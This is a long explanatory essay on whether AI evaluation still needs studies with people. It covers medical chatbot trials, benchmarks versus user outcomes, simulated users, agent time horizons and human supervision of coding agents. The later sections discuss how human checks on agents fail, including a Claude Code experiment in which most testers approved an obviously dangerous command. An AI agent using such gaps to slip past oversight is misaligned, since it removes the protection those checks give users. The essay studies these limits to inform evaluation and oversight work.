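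The sample limits all these findings. Respondents were unpaid volunteers, mostly from a conference that welcomes several disciplines, and the interviewees were probably more interested in human research than most researchers. Bo and colleagues think a sample with more sceptics would show larger differences between disciplines, which is plausible. They work on HCI, responsible AI and system safety, and all have done human research themselves, so they have a professional interest in concluding that it is undervalued.

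Only seven respondents worked in industry, so the survey is mainly about universities and non-profits. Its leading explanations don't apply well to large AI companies. A company that can afford to train a leading model can afford a $300,000 study, and it already has the participants. Its staff may well be short of time, but the company largely decides how they spend it.

### Ethics review

A university researcher who wants to study people usually has to wait for approval from an ethics committee (called an institutional review board in the United States), while one who wants to run a benchmark on a model can normally start the same day. The committee considers what could harm the participants, whether they understand what they are agreeing to, and whether they are free to refuse.

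Technical researchers rated difficulty with ethics rules at 1.6, compared with 0.67 for sociotechnical researchers, who do far more research on people. Familiarity probably explains part of the gap, and if so, training would help. But even experienced researchers lose time, and one sociotechnical interviewee said waiting for approval can interrupt a project.

Many companies and non-profits have no such committee. The main American regulations, called the Common Rule, cover research that the federal government funds or conducts, so they generally don't bind a company that spends its own money. Three of Bo and colleagues' interviewees said the lack of formal review made human research harder outside universities, especially when it was risky. One of them, a manager at a non-profit, funded students at universities so that a committee could oversee the work.

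Two interviewees cited Facebook's emotional contagion study as an example of what can go wrong. For a week in 2012, Facebook reduced the number of positive or negative posts that some users saw, to test whether the mood of their own posts would change. The experiment involved about 689,000 people, and nobody asked for their specific consent. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock reported a very small effect in 2014, and the study caused an outcry. Cornell University's review board had decided that the experiment was outside its remit because Facebook had run it for internal purposes.

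Facebook had no review committee, but it experimented on its users anyway. Companies routinely compare versions of a product by testing them on users, as OpenAI did before it released the flattering update to GPT-4o. A company might conclude from the Facebook case that publishing is the risky part, and keep its results private. Outside researchers would then learn nothing from them, and nobody independent would have considered the users' interests.

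Ethics review is also patchy, or at least poorly reported, in published AI research. Of the papers with human data that McKee identified, 26 per cent reported independent ethics review. The share was 54 per cent at NeurIPS and 10 per cent at AAAI. Some authors may have had approval without mentioning it. One possible reason for the gap between the conferences is a checklist that NeurIPS introduced in 2021. According to *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023), it asks authors about risks to participants, ethics approval and pay. Reporting doesn't seem to be improving everywhere, though. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) found that 78 per cent of MICCAI papers on surgical data lacked ethical reporting for 2023, and 84 per cent for 2025.

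It is also unclear who counts as a participant. McKee notes that the Association for Computational Linguistics distinguishes paid data labelers from human subjects in its checklist for authors. A developer who follows that distinction can collect huge numbers of ratings for RLHF without treating any of the raters as research participants. If the developer asked the same raters why they preferred one answer, in order to publish a finding about people, that would look much more like research that needs approval.

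### Human-washing

Bo and colleagues warn that if conferences respond to the shortage by requiring human studies, the rule might encourage "human-washing", their term for including people superficially to make research look valid. A team with no training in human research could comply by asking a few colleagues whether they liked the system.

Suh and colleagues found similar problems in papers that no conference had required to study people. Of the 237 relevant papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned something like user feedback or human evaluation, 109 had not tested their method with anyone. Among the 128 that had, 13 did not report the number of participants. Some studies asked people whether an explanation was explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse one with grammatical errors or faulty logic. A count of human studies would include these papers, although a developer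 could learn very little from them.

Bo and colleagues would rather make good studies easier to do. They suggest joint supervision for students, fellowships for research on people, and grants that allow for the higher costs of that research. They also want companies to share data with university researchers under independent ethical oversight. These measures address the obstacles that respondents rated highest, except lack of time, which grants can only partly relieve.

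The MICCAI Society now has a special interest group for HCI, whose president, Mathias Unberath, is one of Cho's co-authors. Unberath argues that human factors need a dedicated effort because the methods for studying them differ from those the society's members mostly use. A group like this can help researchers who don't know how to run a user study or whom to ask, but those researchers will still have to find doctors with time to take part.

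## Do tests without people predict what happens with people?

Researchers could do far fewer studies with people if a model's score without people predicted how well people do with it. Developers who rely on benchmarks expect that it roughly does, and that users get better results from a higher-scoring model even if they don't get everything out of it. Many HCI researchers expect the scores to predict this poorly, because users leave things out, ask vague questions and misread answers. A model that does well on complete, carefully worded questions may handle these problems no better than a weaker one. The dispute is about construct validity, which is whether a test measures what people claim it measures. A licensing exam measures medical knowledge, for example, but a developer may cite a chatbot's score on it as evidence that the chatbot is useful to patients.

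Benchmarks could still be a good guide even if people do worse with a model than the model does alone. If users always achieved two-thirds of a model's own score, a developer could calculate their results without recruiting anyone. Benchmarks are a poor guide when a higher score doesn't reliably mean better results for users.

### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a team led from the University of Oxford tested whether language models help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios. In one, a student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Each scenario included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out which ones mattered. The three doctors revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right course of action in each, on a five-point scale from self-care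 to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know those answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups each chatted with a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants imagined being the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group. They also gave the full scenarios and the same questions directly to the models.

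The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of people using the models, so a little under half of its answers named one. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3 per cent of the time, compared with less than 44.2 per cent for people using them. The control group did about as well on this as people using the models.

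The fall from 95 per cent to about a third probably overstates the problem. An answer counted as correct if it named any condition on the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong ones, so longer answers had a better chance. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and the models may well have named more when asked directly. The choice of what to do next is a fairer comparison, because participants and models both had to pick one of five options. That choice also decides whether a patient gets care in time. Accuracy on it fell by about 12 points, and the drop for Llama 3 was small enough that it could be due to chance.

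But the scoring doesn't explain why people with a model that could nearly always name a relevant condition did worse at naming one than the control group, who had a search engine.

### Where the information went

Some of the information never reached the models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

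Two other participants sent GPT-4o very similar messages about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of bleeding around the brain. It told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the participant who got the right advice had said the headache came on suddenly, an important clue, though Bean and colleagues present this as an example of inconsistency in the model. Someone with a poor mental model of the chatbot, or of headaches, wouldn't know to mention the sudden onset.

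The models nevertheless mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations:

| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Mentioned one in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Command R+ had the lowest score alone and the highest in conversation, although the differences between the models in conversation could be chance.

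The average fell by about 26 points between the full scenario and the conversation, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were right. Of the conditions participants put in their answers, 39 per cent were right, little better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

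A much smaller study also suggests that laypeople find it hard to judge medical answers. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five doctors found clear differences in quality between ChatGPT's, Gemini's and Claude's answers to patients' questions, while ten laypeople rated all three about equally well.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether an ordinary benchmark would have predicted participants' poor results. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, and found that the models' scores were largely uncorrelated with participants' results on each scenario. In several cases a model scored over 80 per cent on the questions while fewer than 20 per cent of its users succeeded. Some of these comparisons rest on very few questions (six for tinnitus), which would hide a modest correlation. The study also tested only three models, all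 from the same period, so it can't show whether a much better one would have helped.

### Newer models

Participants used the models between August and October 2024, so all three were out of date when the results appeared in 2026. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but thought it unclear whether users would benefit. They want developers to test models with real users before releasing them for medical advice. In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Adam Mahdi, one of the senior researchers, compares such testing to clinical trials of new medicines. The comparison is imperfect because chatbots, unlike drugs, usually change while researchers are testing them.

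Randomised trials of any medical model are scarce. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 4,609 studies up to late 2025, of which only 19 were prospective randomised trials with real-world data. Most evidence on whether the gap has narrowed is therefore indirect.

Trials with medically trained users have sometimes had better results than the Oxford one. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked through written cases. Those with a language model chose the correct main diagnosis 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without one. In *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, a model did not make student teams faster or more accurate in simulated emergencies. The teams often deferred to it, and in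 3 of the 18 scenarios every team that had it chose a wrong answer.

Doctors' results vary too. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes two trials of GPT-4. In one, 50 doctors scored 76 per cent on diagnosis with it and 74 per cent without. In the other, which involved 92 doctors, it raised scores on patient management by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case. A medical student or doctor is more likely than a layperson to know which details matter and to recognise a good suggestion. But none of these trials compared an old model with a new one on the same task, so they can't show whether better models have reduced the loss.

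In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues tested newer models for one of the faults that the Oxford trial had exposed, without human participants. They wrote four scripts in which a patient starts with a vague, harmless-sounding message and reveals the danger later. In one, the patient reports vomiting and suspects food poisoning, then reveals that they are diabetic and have skipped an insulin injection. In July 2026, the researchers sent the scripts to three models chosen to resemble the versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude that ordinary people use.

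In 9 of the 12 combinations of script and model, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. None of the three models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or regular medicines in its first reply. When the researchers added a short instruction to ask the most urgent questions first, none of the 12 combinations gave early advice, but still only one model asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines in its first reply.

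This is some evidence that the problem persisted in models released after 2024, and that developers could fix part of it with little effort. It supports the HCI case less than it may seem, because Hua and colleagues found the fault in new models without participants. Once a study with people has shown that patients leave out important facts, researchers can write a test in which a scripted patient does the same. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a larger test of this kind, with 1,000 simulated consultations about headaches. When the simulated patients gave 20 per cent of the relevant information, the share of cases in which a model identified that a decision wasn't yet possible rose only from 5.2 to 13.8 per cent.

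Tests without people can also make a model look worse than it is. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 60 written cases and a four-level scale of urgency. According to Hua and colleagues, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within a day or two, instead of going to an emergency department, in more than half of the emergencies. But *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) compared five models in constrained and more natural formats. They averaged 63.6 per cent in the constrained format and 70.1 per cent in the natural one. One of the constrained prompts made the model choose a single letter even if it would normally have asked a question first.

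Researchers have a harder time scripting what happens after a model makes a mistake. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a study of a language model that advised clinicians in 16 Kenyan clinics. The model gave harmful advice in 7.8 per cent of consultations, and clinicians adopted at least part of that advice 59 per cent of the time. A review found that no patient came to harm. A test of the model alone could have measured how often it gave harmful advice, but not how often clinicians adopted it.

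### Exam questions as conversations

Medicine may be an unusually hard case, because patients have to choose what to report. In 2022 Mina Lee and colleagues proposed HALIE, a framework for evaluating language models through their interactions with people on five types of task. In one, people used a model to answer questions from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, but the study included only 30 questions. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used 396, on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning.

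In one study, 650 online workers answered MMLU questions by chatting with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much weaker model. They could word their messages however they liked, and earned 10 cents for each right answer. Some tried each question alone before turning to the chatbot.

The researchers then tested the models alone in two ways. When a model could reply only with the letter of its answer, as on many public rankings, its accuracy in a subject differed from its users' accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. When it could reply freely, as a chatbot does, the difference was 10 points. About half of the error in the usual test therefore came from its artificial format, which developers can change without involving users.

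GPT-4o beat Llama on the benchmark, and its users also did better than Llama's, but by a much smaller margin. With free replies, GPT-4o on its own was 25 points ahead. Its users were 9 points ahead if they went straight to the chatbot and 5 points ahead if they had tried the question first. The margin shrank partly because people already know some answers and can catch some mistakes, so a weak model hurts their results less than you would expect from its score.

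The benchmark did not predict users' accuracy on individual questions well. The correlation between a model's accuracy on a question and its users' accuracy was about 0.45. Chang and colleagues would have expected at least 0.88 if the two had really been the same. They examined more than 300 conversations in which the user wrongly answered a question that GPT-4o always got right alone. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36 per cent of these conversations, no clear answer in 43 per cent and a wrong answer in 21 per cent. Often the user had asked a related question and left out something essential, such as a number in a maths problem.

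Unlike in the Oxford trial, most of the problems here arose before the model answered. Users could have avoided much of this by pasting in the question, but they passed it on almost word for word and submitted the model's answer, as a benchmark assumes, in only 34 per cent of all conversations. The chatbots were still useful. Workers who had first tried a question alone corrected 54 per cent of their wrong answers with AI help, though they also changed 10 per cent of their right answers to wrong ones.

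### Programmers

Developers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks with AI (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 39) in a study that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran between February and June 2025. According to Fortune, 16 developers completed 246 tasks on projects they already worked on, and used AI for half of them. They had expected it to save time. One might expect a good coding model to help programmers reliably, because they know their own tasks well and can run the code to see whether it works.

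This result was soon out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second METR trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18 per cent less time for the ten developers who had taken part in the earlier trial and 4 per cent less for the newcomers. Both estimates are compatible with no effect.

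METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours and that would otherwise take 20. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put people off too. This supports the complaint that findings about users go out of date. It also shows that a popular tool can become difficult to study, because people don't want to be in a control group that has to work without it.

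METR's next design, in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoided this problem by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model (trains it further on new data). METR randomly gave each of them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast.

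This is good evidence that users benefit from a better model, at least on a task like this one. The study was a pilot with a single task. That task resembles a benchmark because participants could check their progress by timing the program, whereas much other work has no such check.

Faster coding doesn't necessarily mean more finished software either. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analysed records from 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. AI agents raised coding productivity, but the companies' software output rose less. Colleagues took longer to review the code, made more comments and sent more of it back for revision.

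### Three AI tutors

Three randomised trials of AI tutors in 2026 had very different results. In Sierra Leone, teachers led classes in using Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks. Google DeepMind reported in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* that maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Stronger students gained the most.

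*One Click Away*, by Oreopoulos and Low, reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Students in remedial maths sessions used Khan Academy, an online learning service, with an AI tutor that coached them instead of giving answers. They seldom used the tutor, and their gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without it.

Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades at an American university by 0.37 standard deviations compared with other sections of the same course, according to *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*. That would move an average student to about the 36th percentile.

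The trials differed in their tutors, students' ages, countries and measures of success, so they can't show which tutor is best or why one group gained and another lost. But they suggest that a tutor's effect depends heavily on how students use it. Even an excellent tutor achieves little if students don't open it, and testing its explanations wouldn't show whether they will.

Testing students while they use AI can also mislead about how much they have learned. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, reviewed 20 studies that could establish cause and effect. Students did better at maths practice, programming and writing while they had AI, but results were mixed when they later worked without it. A school that wants to know whether students have learned has to test them afterwards without AI. More of these causal studies are appearing, and Stanford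 SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 in its November update.

### Simulated users

A simulated user is a language model prompted to play a person in a test. The developer gives it a goal, some facts and often a personality, and it exchanges messages with the model under test until it reaches the goal or quits. A developer can run thousands of these conversations and repeat them on the next model, which would be impractical with real people.

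The simplest simulators rely on a prompt. For the Oxford trial, Bean and colleagues told GPT-4o to act as a patient without medical knowledge, use everyday language, keep its messages short and not invent symptoms. Other simulators use more information about real people. In *PRISM-X* (2026), each participant in a human study had a simulated double based on their demographics and their own description of their values. The simulator in the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) sets what its health users want and how many messages they send based on patterns in 10,965 real conversations.

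Bean and colleagues' simulated patients did far better than the real participants, naming a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time and choosing the right course of action 57.3 per cent of the time. They were also too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action in all ten runs or in none. Their results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would get right, and didn't predict this at all for naming conditions.

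Chang and colleagues had more success by training GPT-4o on the conversations from their own study. They used 237 of the questions for training and kept the other 159 for testing. The table shows how closely each method's accuracy on the test questions correlated with that of real users, where 1 would be a perfect match:

| Method | Users of GPT-4o | Users of Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, letter only | 0.30 | 0.21 |
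| Model alone, free reply | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Earlier simulator (prompt only) | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Chang and colleagues' simulator before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Chang and colleagues' simulator after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The trained simulator was the best predictor for both models, though for Llama it was only slightly better than leaving the user out and letting the model reply freely. Neither untrained simulator was clearly better than that free-reply test, and for Llama both were much worse. Before training, Chang and colleagues' simulator greatly overestimated users' accuracy because it didn't make human mistakes. Training it required thousands of conversations with real people, and Chang and colleagues tried the trained version only on the same kinds of question and the same two models.

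More recent comparisons have found similar faults in simulators for AI agents. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 451 people and 31 simulators played the customer in τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service requests. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote too much alike, and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulators also rated the agents more favourably than people did.

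The choice of simulator also affects the results. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) kept the same agent and changed only the model that played the customer. Switching from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 changed the agent's success rate by nearly 9 percentage points. Developers who tested two agents with different simulators could easily mistake such a change for a difference between the agents.

Researchers can measure some of these faults. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) compares how much of the important information in a conversation comes from the user, with this ratio:

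ρ = [u(sim) / (1 − u(sim))] / [u(real) / (1 − u(real))]

Here u(sim) is the share of information that simulated users supply, and u(real) is the share that real users supply. When the two shares are equal, ρ is 1. If real users supply 40 per cent and simulated users 60 per cent, ρ is (0.6/0.4) / (0.4/0.6), or 2.25. Testing with simulated users who supply this much more than real users would hide the problem of incomplete descriptions that Bean and colleagues found.

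Developers need real conversations to calculate the ratio. Some are already public, such as the 909 on maths tutoring and writing in *SimulatorArena* (2025). A simulator can therefore make a study with people more useful, but developers can't know whether to trust it on a new kind of task until they compare it with people doing that task.

### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could settle much of this dispute by running the same tasks with and without people on several successive models. They would score each model alone, and then randomly assign people to use one of the models or none. Suppose three models score 60, 80 and 95 per cent alone. These invented figures show two ways the experiment could turn out:

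| | Oldest model | Middle model | Newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| People, if scores are a good guide | 40% | 53% | 63% |
| People, if scores are a poor guide | 40% | 42% | 41% |

In the middle row, people always score about two-thirds as high as the model. A developer who had established this could skip user studies for the next model and focus on improving it. In the bottom row, a much better model hardly helps anyone, and the developer would have to find out what keeps users from benefiting.

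Existing studies cover only parts of this design. The Oxford trial used three models from one period, ChatBench used a strong and a weak model, and METR's pilot used two successive models but only one task. The answer may also differ between tasks, since METR's participants could time their program after every change but the Oxford participants could not check a diagnosis.

Each round of the experiment should retest an older model, because people may get better at using chatbots and researchers could otherwise attribute that improvement to the new model. Running simulated users alongside the human participants would show whether a simulator built from one model's users can predict how people will do with the next model.

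Such an experiment needn't be very expensive. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in all, and have published their scenarios and data. Another team could repeat the trial with current models for a similar sum plus staff time, though it should add new scenarios in case the models were trained on the published ones.

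## Does the human side still matter when AI agents work alone?

An experiment of that kind would measure how well people do in conversation with a model. But developers increasingly offer AI agents, which may work for hours before anyone sees a result. Researchers who regard the user as a temporary part of the system conclude that studies of people will become less useful every year. The opposing view is that people will make fewer decisions but each will matter more. Someone who gives an agent a badly chosen goal for a week's work may not discover the mistake until the agent has finished.

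### How long a task an agent can do

METR rates agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. Each agent attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people needed. In simplified form, the curve is

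P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time people take, k controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the agent's time horizon. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so the horizon is the length of task that the agent completes half the time.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models were reaching up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

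A 27-hour horizon is measured by how long tasks take people. Agents usually finish several times faster, so an agent with this horizon would usually work alone for much less than 27 hours. The figure also doesn't mean that an agent can replace 27 hours of an experienced employee's work. METR's professionals start each task without knowing the project, as a new freelancer would, and most of the tasks have clear instructions and a result that a program can score.

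Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for working unsupervised. If k were 1, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of just under seven hours, but 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. This value of k is invented. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short.

The trend is more certain than the individual numbers. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. If the human task times were systematically off, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take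 humans 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

It is less clear how far the progress extends to work without a clear right answer. METR also had models design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI tried six current models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

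At OpenAI, agents working without help completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but agents failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam compares such company data with extrapolations from benchmarks. He calculates that benchmarks implied an 80 per cent horizon, the length of task an agent completes 80 per cent of the time, of 26.7 hours in September 2026. This was 133 times the figure for real research inside OpenAI, which puts OpenAI's figure at about 12 minutes. Naam reconstructed the 26.7 hours from general capability scores rather than taking it from a METR measurement, so some of the gap may come from the extrapolation. But agents that complete less than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks and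 are reliable only on very short ones still need somebody to check their work.

*OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that agents now do three days of work for every day its researchers work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds that people still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. This is roughly what the second view predicts, though the company has an obvious interest in saying that people remain in charge.

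### From approving to supervising

The best public data on how people supervise agents come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Its coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Users can also interrupt the agent during a turn, the stretch of work between its starting and stopping. Both habits changed with experience:

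| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needs no approvals | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but they let it run and step in when something goes wrong instead of approving every step. This is plausible, but part of the rise in interruptions may come from the change in approach itself, because a user who approves each step can refuse one and has less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. And the number of interruptions doesn't show whether people stepped in at the right moments.

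In 32 per cent of interruptions, users were supplying missing technical context or correcting the agent, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The agent also stopped on its own, most often (35 per cent) to offer a choice between approaches. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Much of what people contributed was therefore information about what they wanted or about their own project, which a better model would not necessarily have.

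Other figures suggest that people are becoming less necessary. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Among outside customers, people were involved in 87 per cent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. Both percentages are probably too high, because Anthropic had Claude classify the actions and it sometimes recorded human involvement when there was none.

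### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the trouble with this kind of supervision in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. A designer who considers people unreliable automates as much as possible. But the operator must still do whatever the designer couldn't automate, which tends to be the hardest part of the job. The operator also has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

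Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. An alarm would help, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. If the designer chose a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than a person, the operator can't check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

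Taking over is also difficult. The system usually hands over control when something unusual has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than routine work requires. But skills fade without practice, and operators get little practice when the work is automated. They also need time to work out what is happening. Bainbridge pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant had learned the job by hand, but their successors would never have that experience. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

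The same could happen to a programmer who checks 20 pieces of an agent's work each week. If one in ten contains a serious mistake, she sees two a week and stays in practice at spotting them. If one in a thousand does, she sees about one a year, and she may no longer write enough code herself to recognise it.

Her position is still easier than a plant operator's. She can usually stop the agent, take a day to read the code and undo the damage. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of actions by its customers' agents were irreversible. Bainbridge's argument is therefore strongest for actions that nobody can undo. It also applies only while people still have to step in when the system fails. If agents become reliable enough that nobody has to, the operator's lost skills won't matter, but the argument doesn't predict how soon that will happen.

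### Automation bias and the permission prompt

Automation bias, one cause of over-reliance, is the tendency to trust an automated system's output over other evidence, or to overlook a problem because the system gave no warning. In 2026 Anthropic ran an experiment that comes close to measuring this bias. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 describes the experiment in *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*.

A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding tasks with Claude Code. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with an obviously dangerous command, though approving it would cause no harm. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

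The experiment doesn't show why they approved it. Without a group that saw the same command from another source, Anthropic couldn't separate trust in the AI from the habit of clicking "yes". The testers also had no files of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test could do real damage. The fall to 5 per cent suggests that habit contributed, although the testers who got through 50 requests may already have been less careful than the others.

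Real users approved 97 per cent of permission requests, but they rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code submitted for approval. People may pay more attention to large decisions, which would support the view that research should focus on a few of those. But users may reject a plan just because they wanted something else, so the rejection rate doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step in a plan they liked.

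In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, which doesn't ask the user for each approval, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, auto mode caught more dangerous commands in testing than manual review did. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, because users get more done with an agent that doesn't keep stopping. Still, the example supports both sides, because Anthropic relied partly on an experiment on people when it took them out of a decision. Studying users can be worthwhile even if the conclusion is that they should do less.

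### When a person makes the result worse

If people add little to small decisions, they might still improve a system's results overall. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, define complementarity as the case where a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone:

r(person and AI) > max(r(person alone), r(AI alone))

where r measures the quality of the outcome. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested how often this happens in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured the difference between the pair and the better of the two alone as Hedges' g, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between the averages:

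| Experiments | Pair compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |
| Choosing between options | −0.27 |
| Creating something | +0.19 (could be chance) |

The human-AI pairs beat people working alone by 0.64, but on average they did worse than the better partner alone (95 per cent confidence interval for the loss, 0.07 to 0.39). Showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence made no clear difference. Only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks.

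Two of the tasks illustrate the pattern. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 69 per cent. At identifying birds in photographs, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 90 per cent. In both tasks,

pair's score = AI's score + mistakes people fixed − right answers people spoiled

With the reviews, people spoiled four more answers per hundred than they fixed. With the birds, they fixed 17 more than they spoiled, probably because they knew enough to tell when the AI was wrong.

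Someone who wants people out of the loop can point out that AI systems are overtaking people at more and more tasks, which moves those tasks into the group with the largest losses. An HCI researcher can answer that both of the human terms in the formula depend on how the person and the system work together. On this view, a loss shows that the partnership was badly designed, and only research on people could show how to improve it. Which side the result supports depends on whether a better design exists for the task. The finding that explanations and confidence displays didn't help is discouraging for the HCI side, since these were two of its main proposals.

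The formula also requires that everyone agree on the right answer. A person who decides what an agent should build, or whether a company should release it, has no agreed answer to check against, so we can learn little from Vaccaro and colleagues' results about the large decisions still left to people.

Their results are now mostly of historical interest because the experiments predate today's agents. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues also observe that earlier research considered only one step of a collaboration at a time. Over a longer period, a programmer checks more carefully after finding a mistake, then relaxes as the agent proves reliable again. An action that users like in the moment can therefore make later work worse, for example by encouraging them to stop checking.

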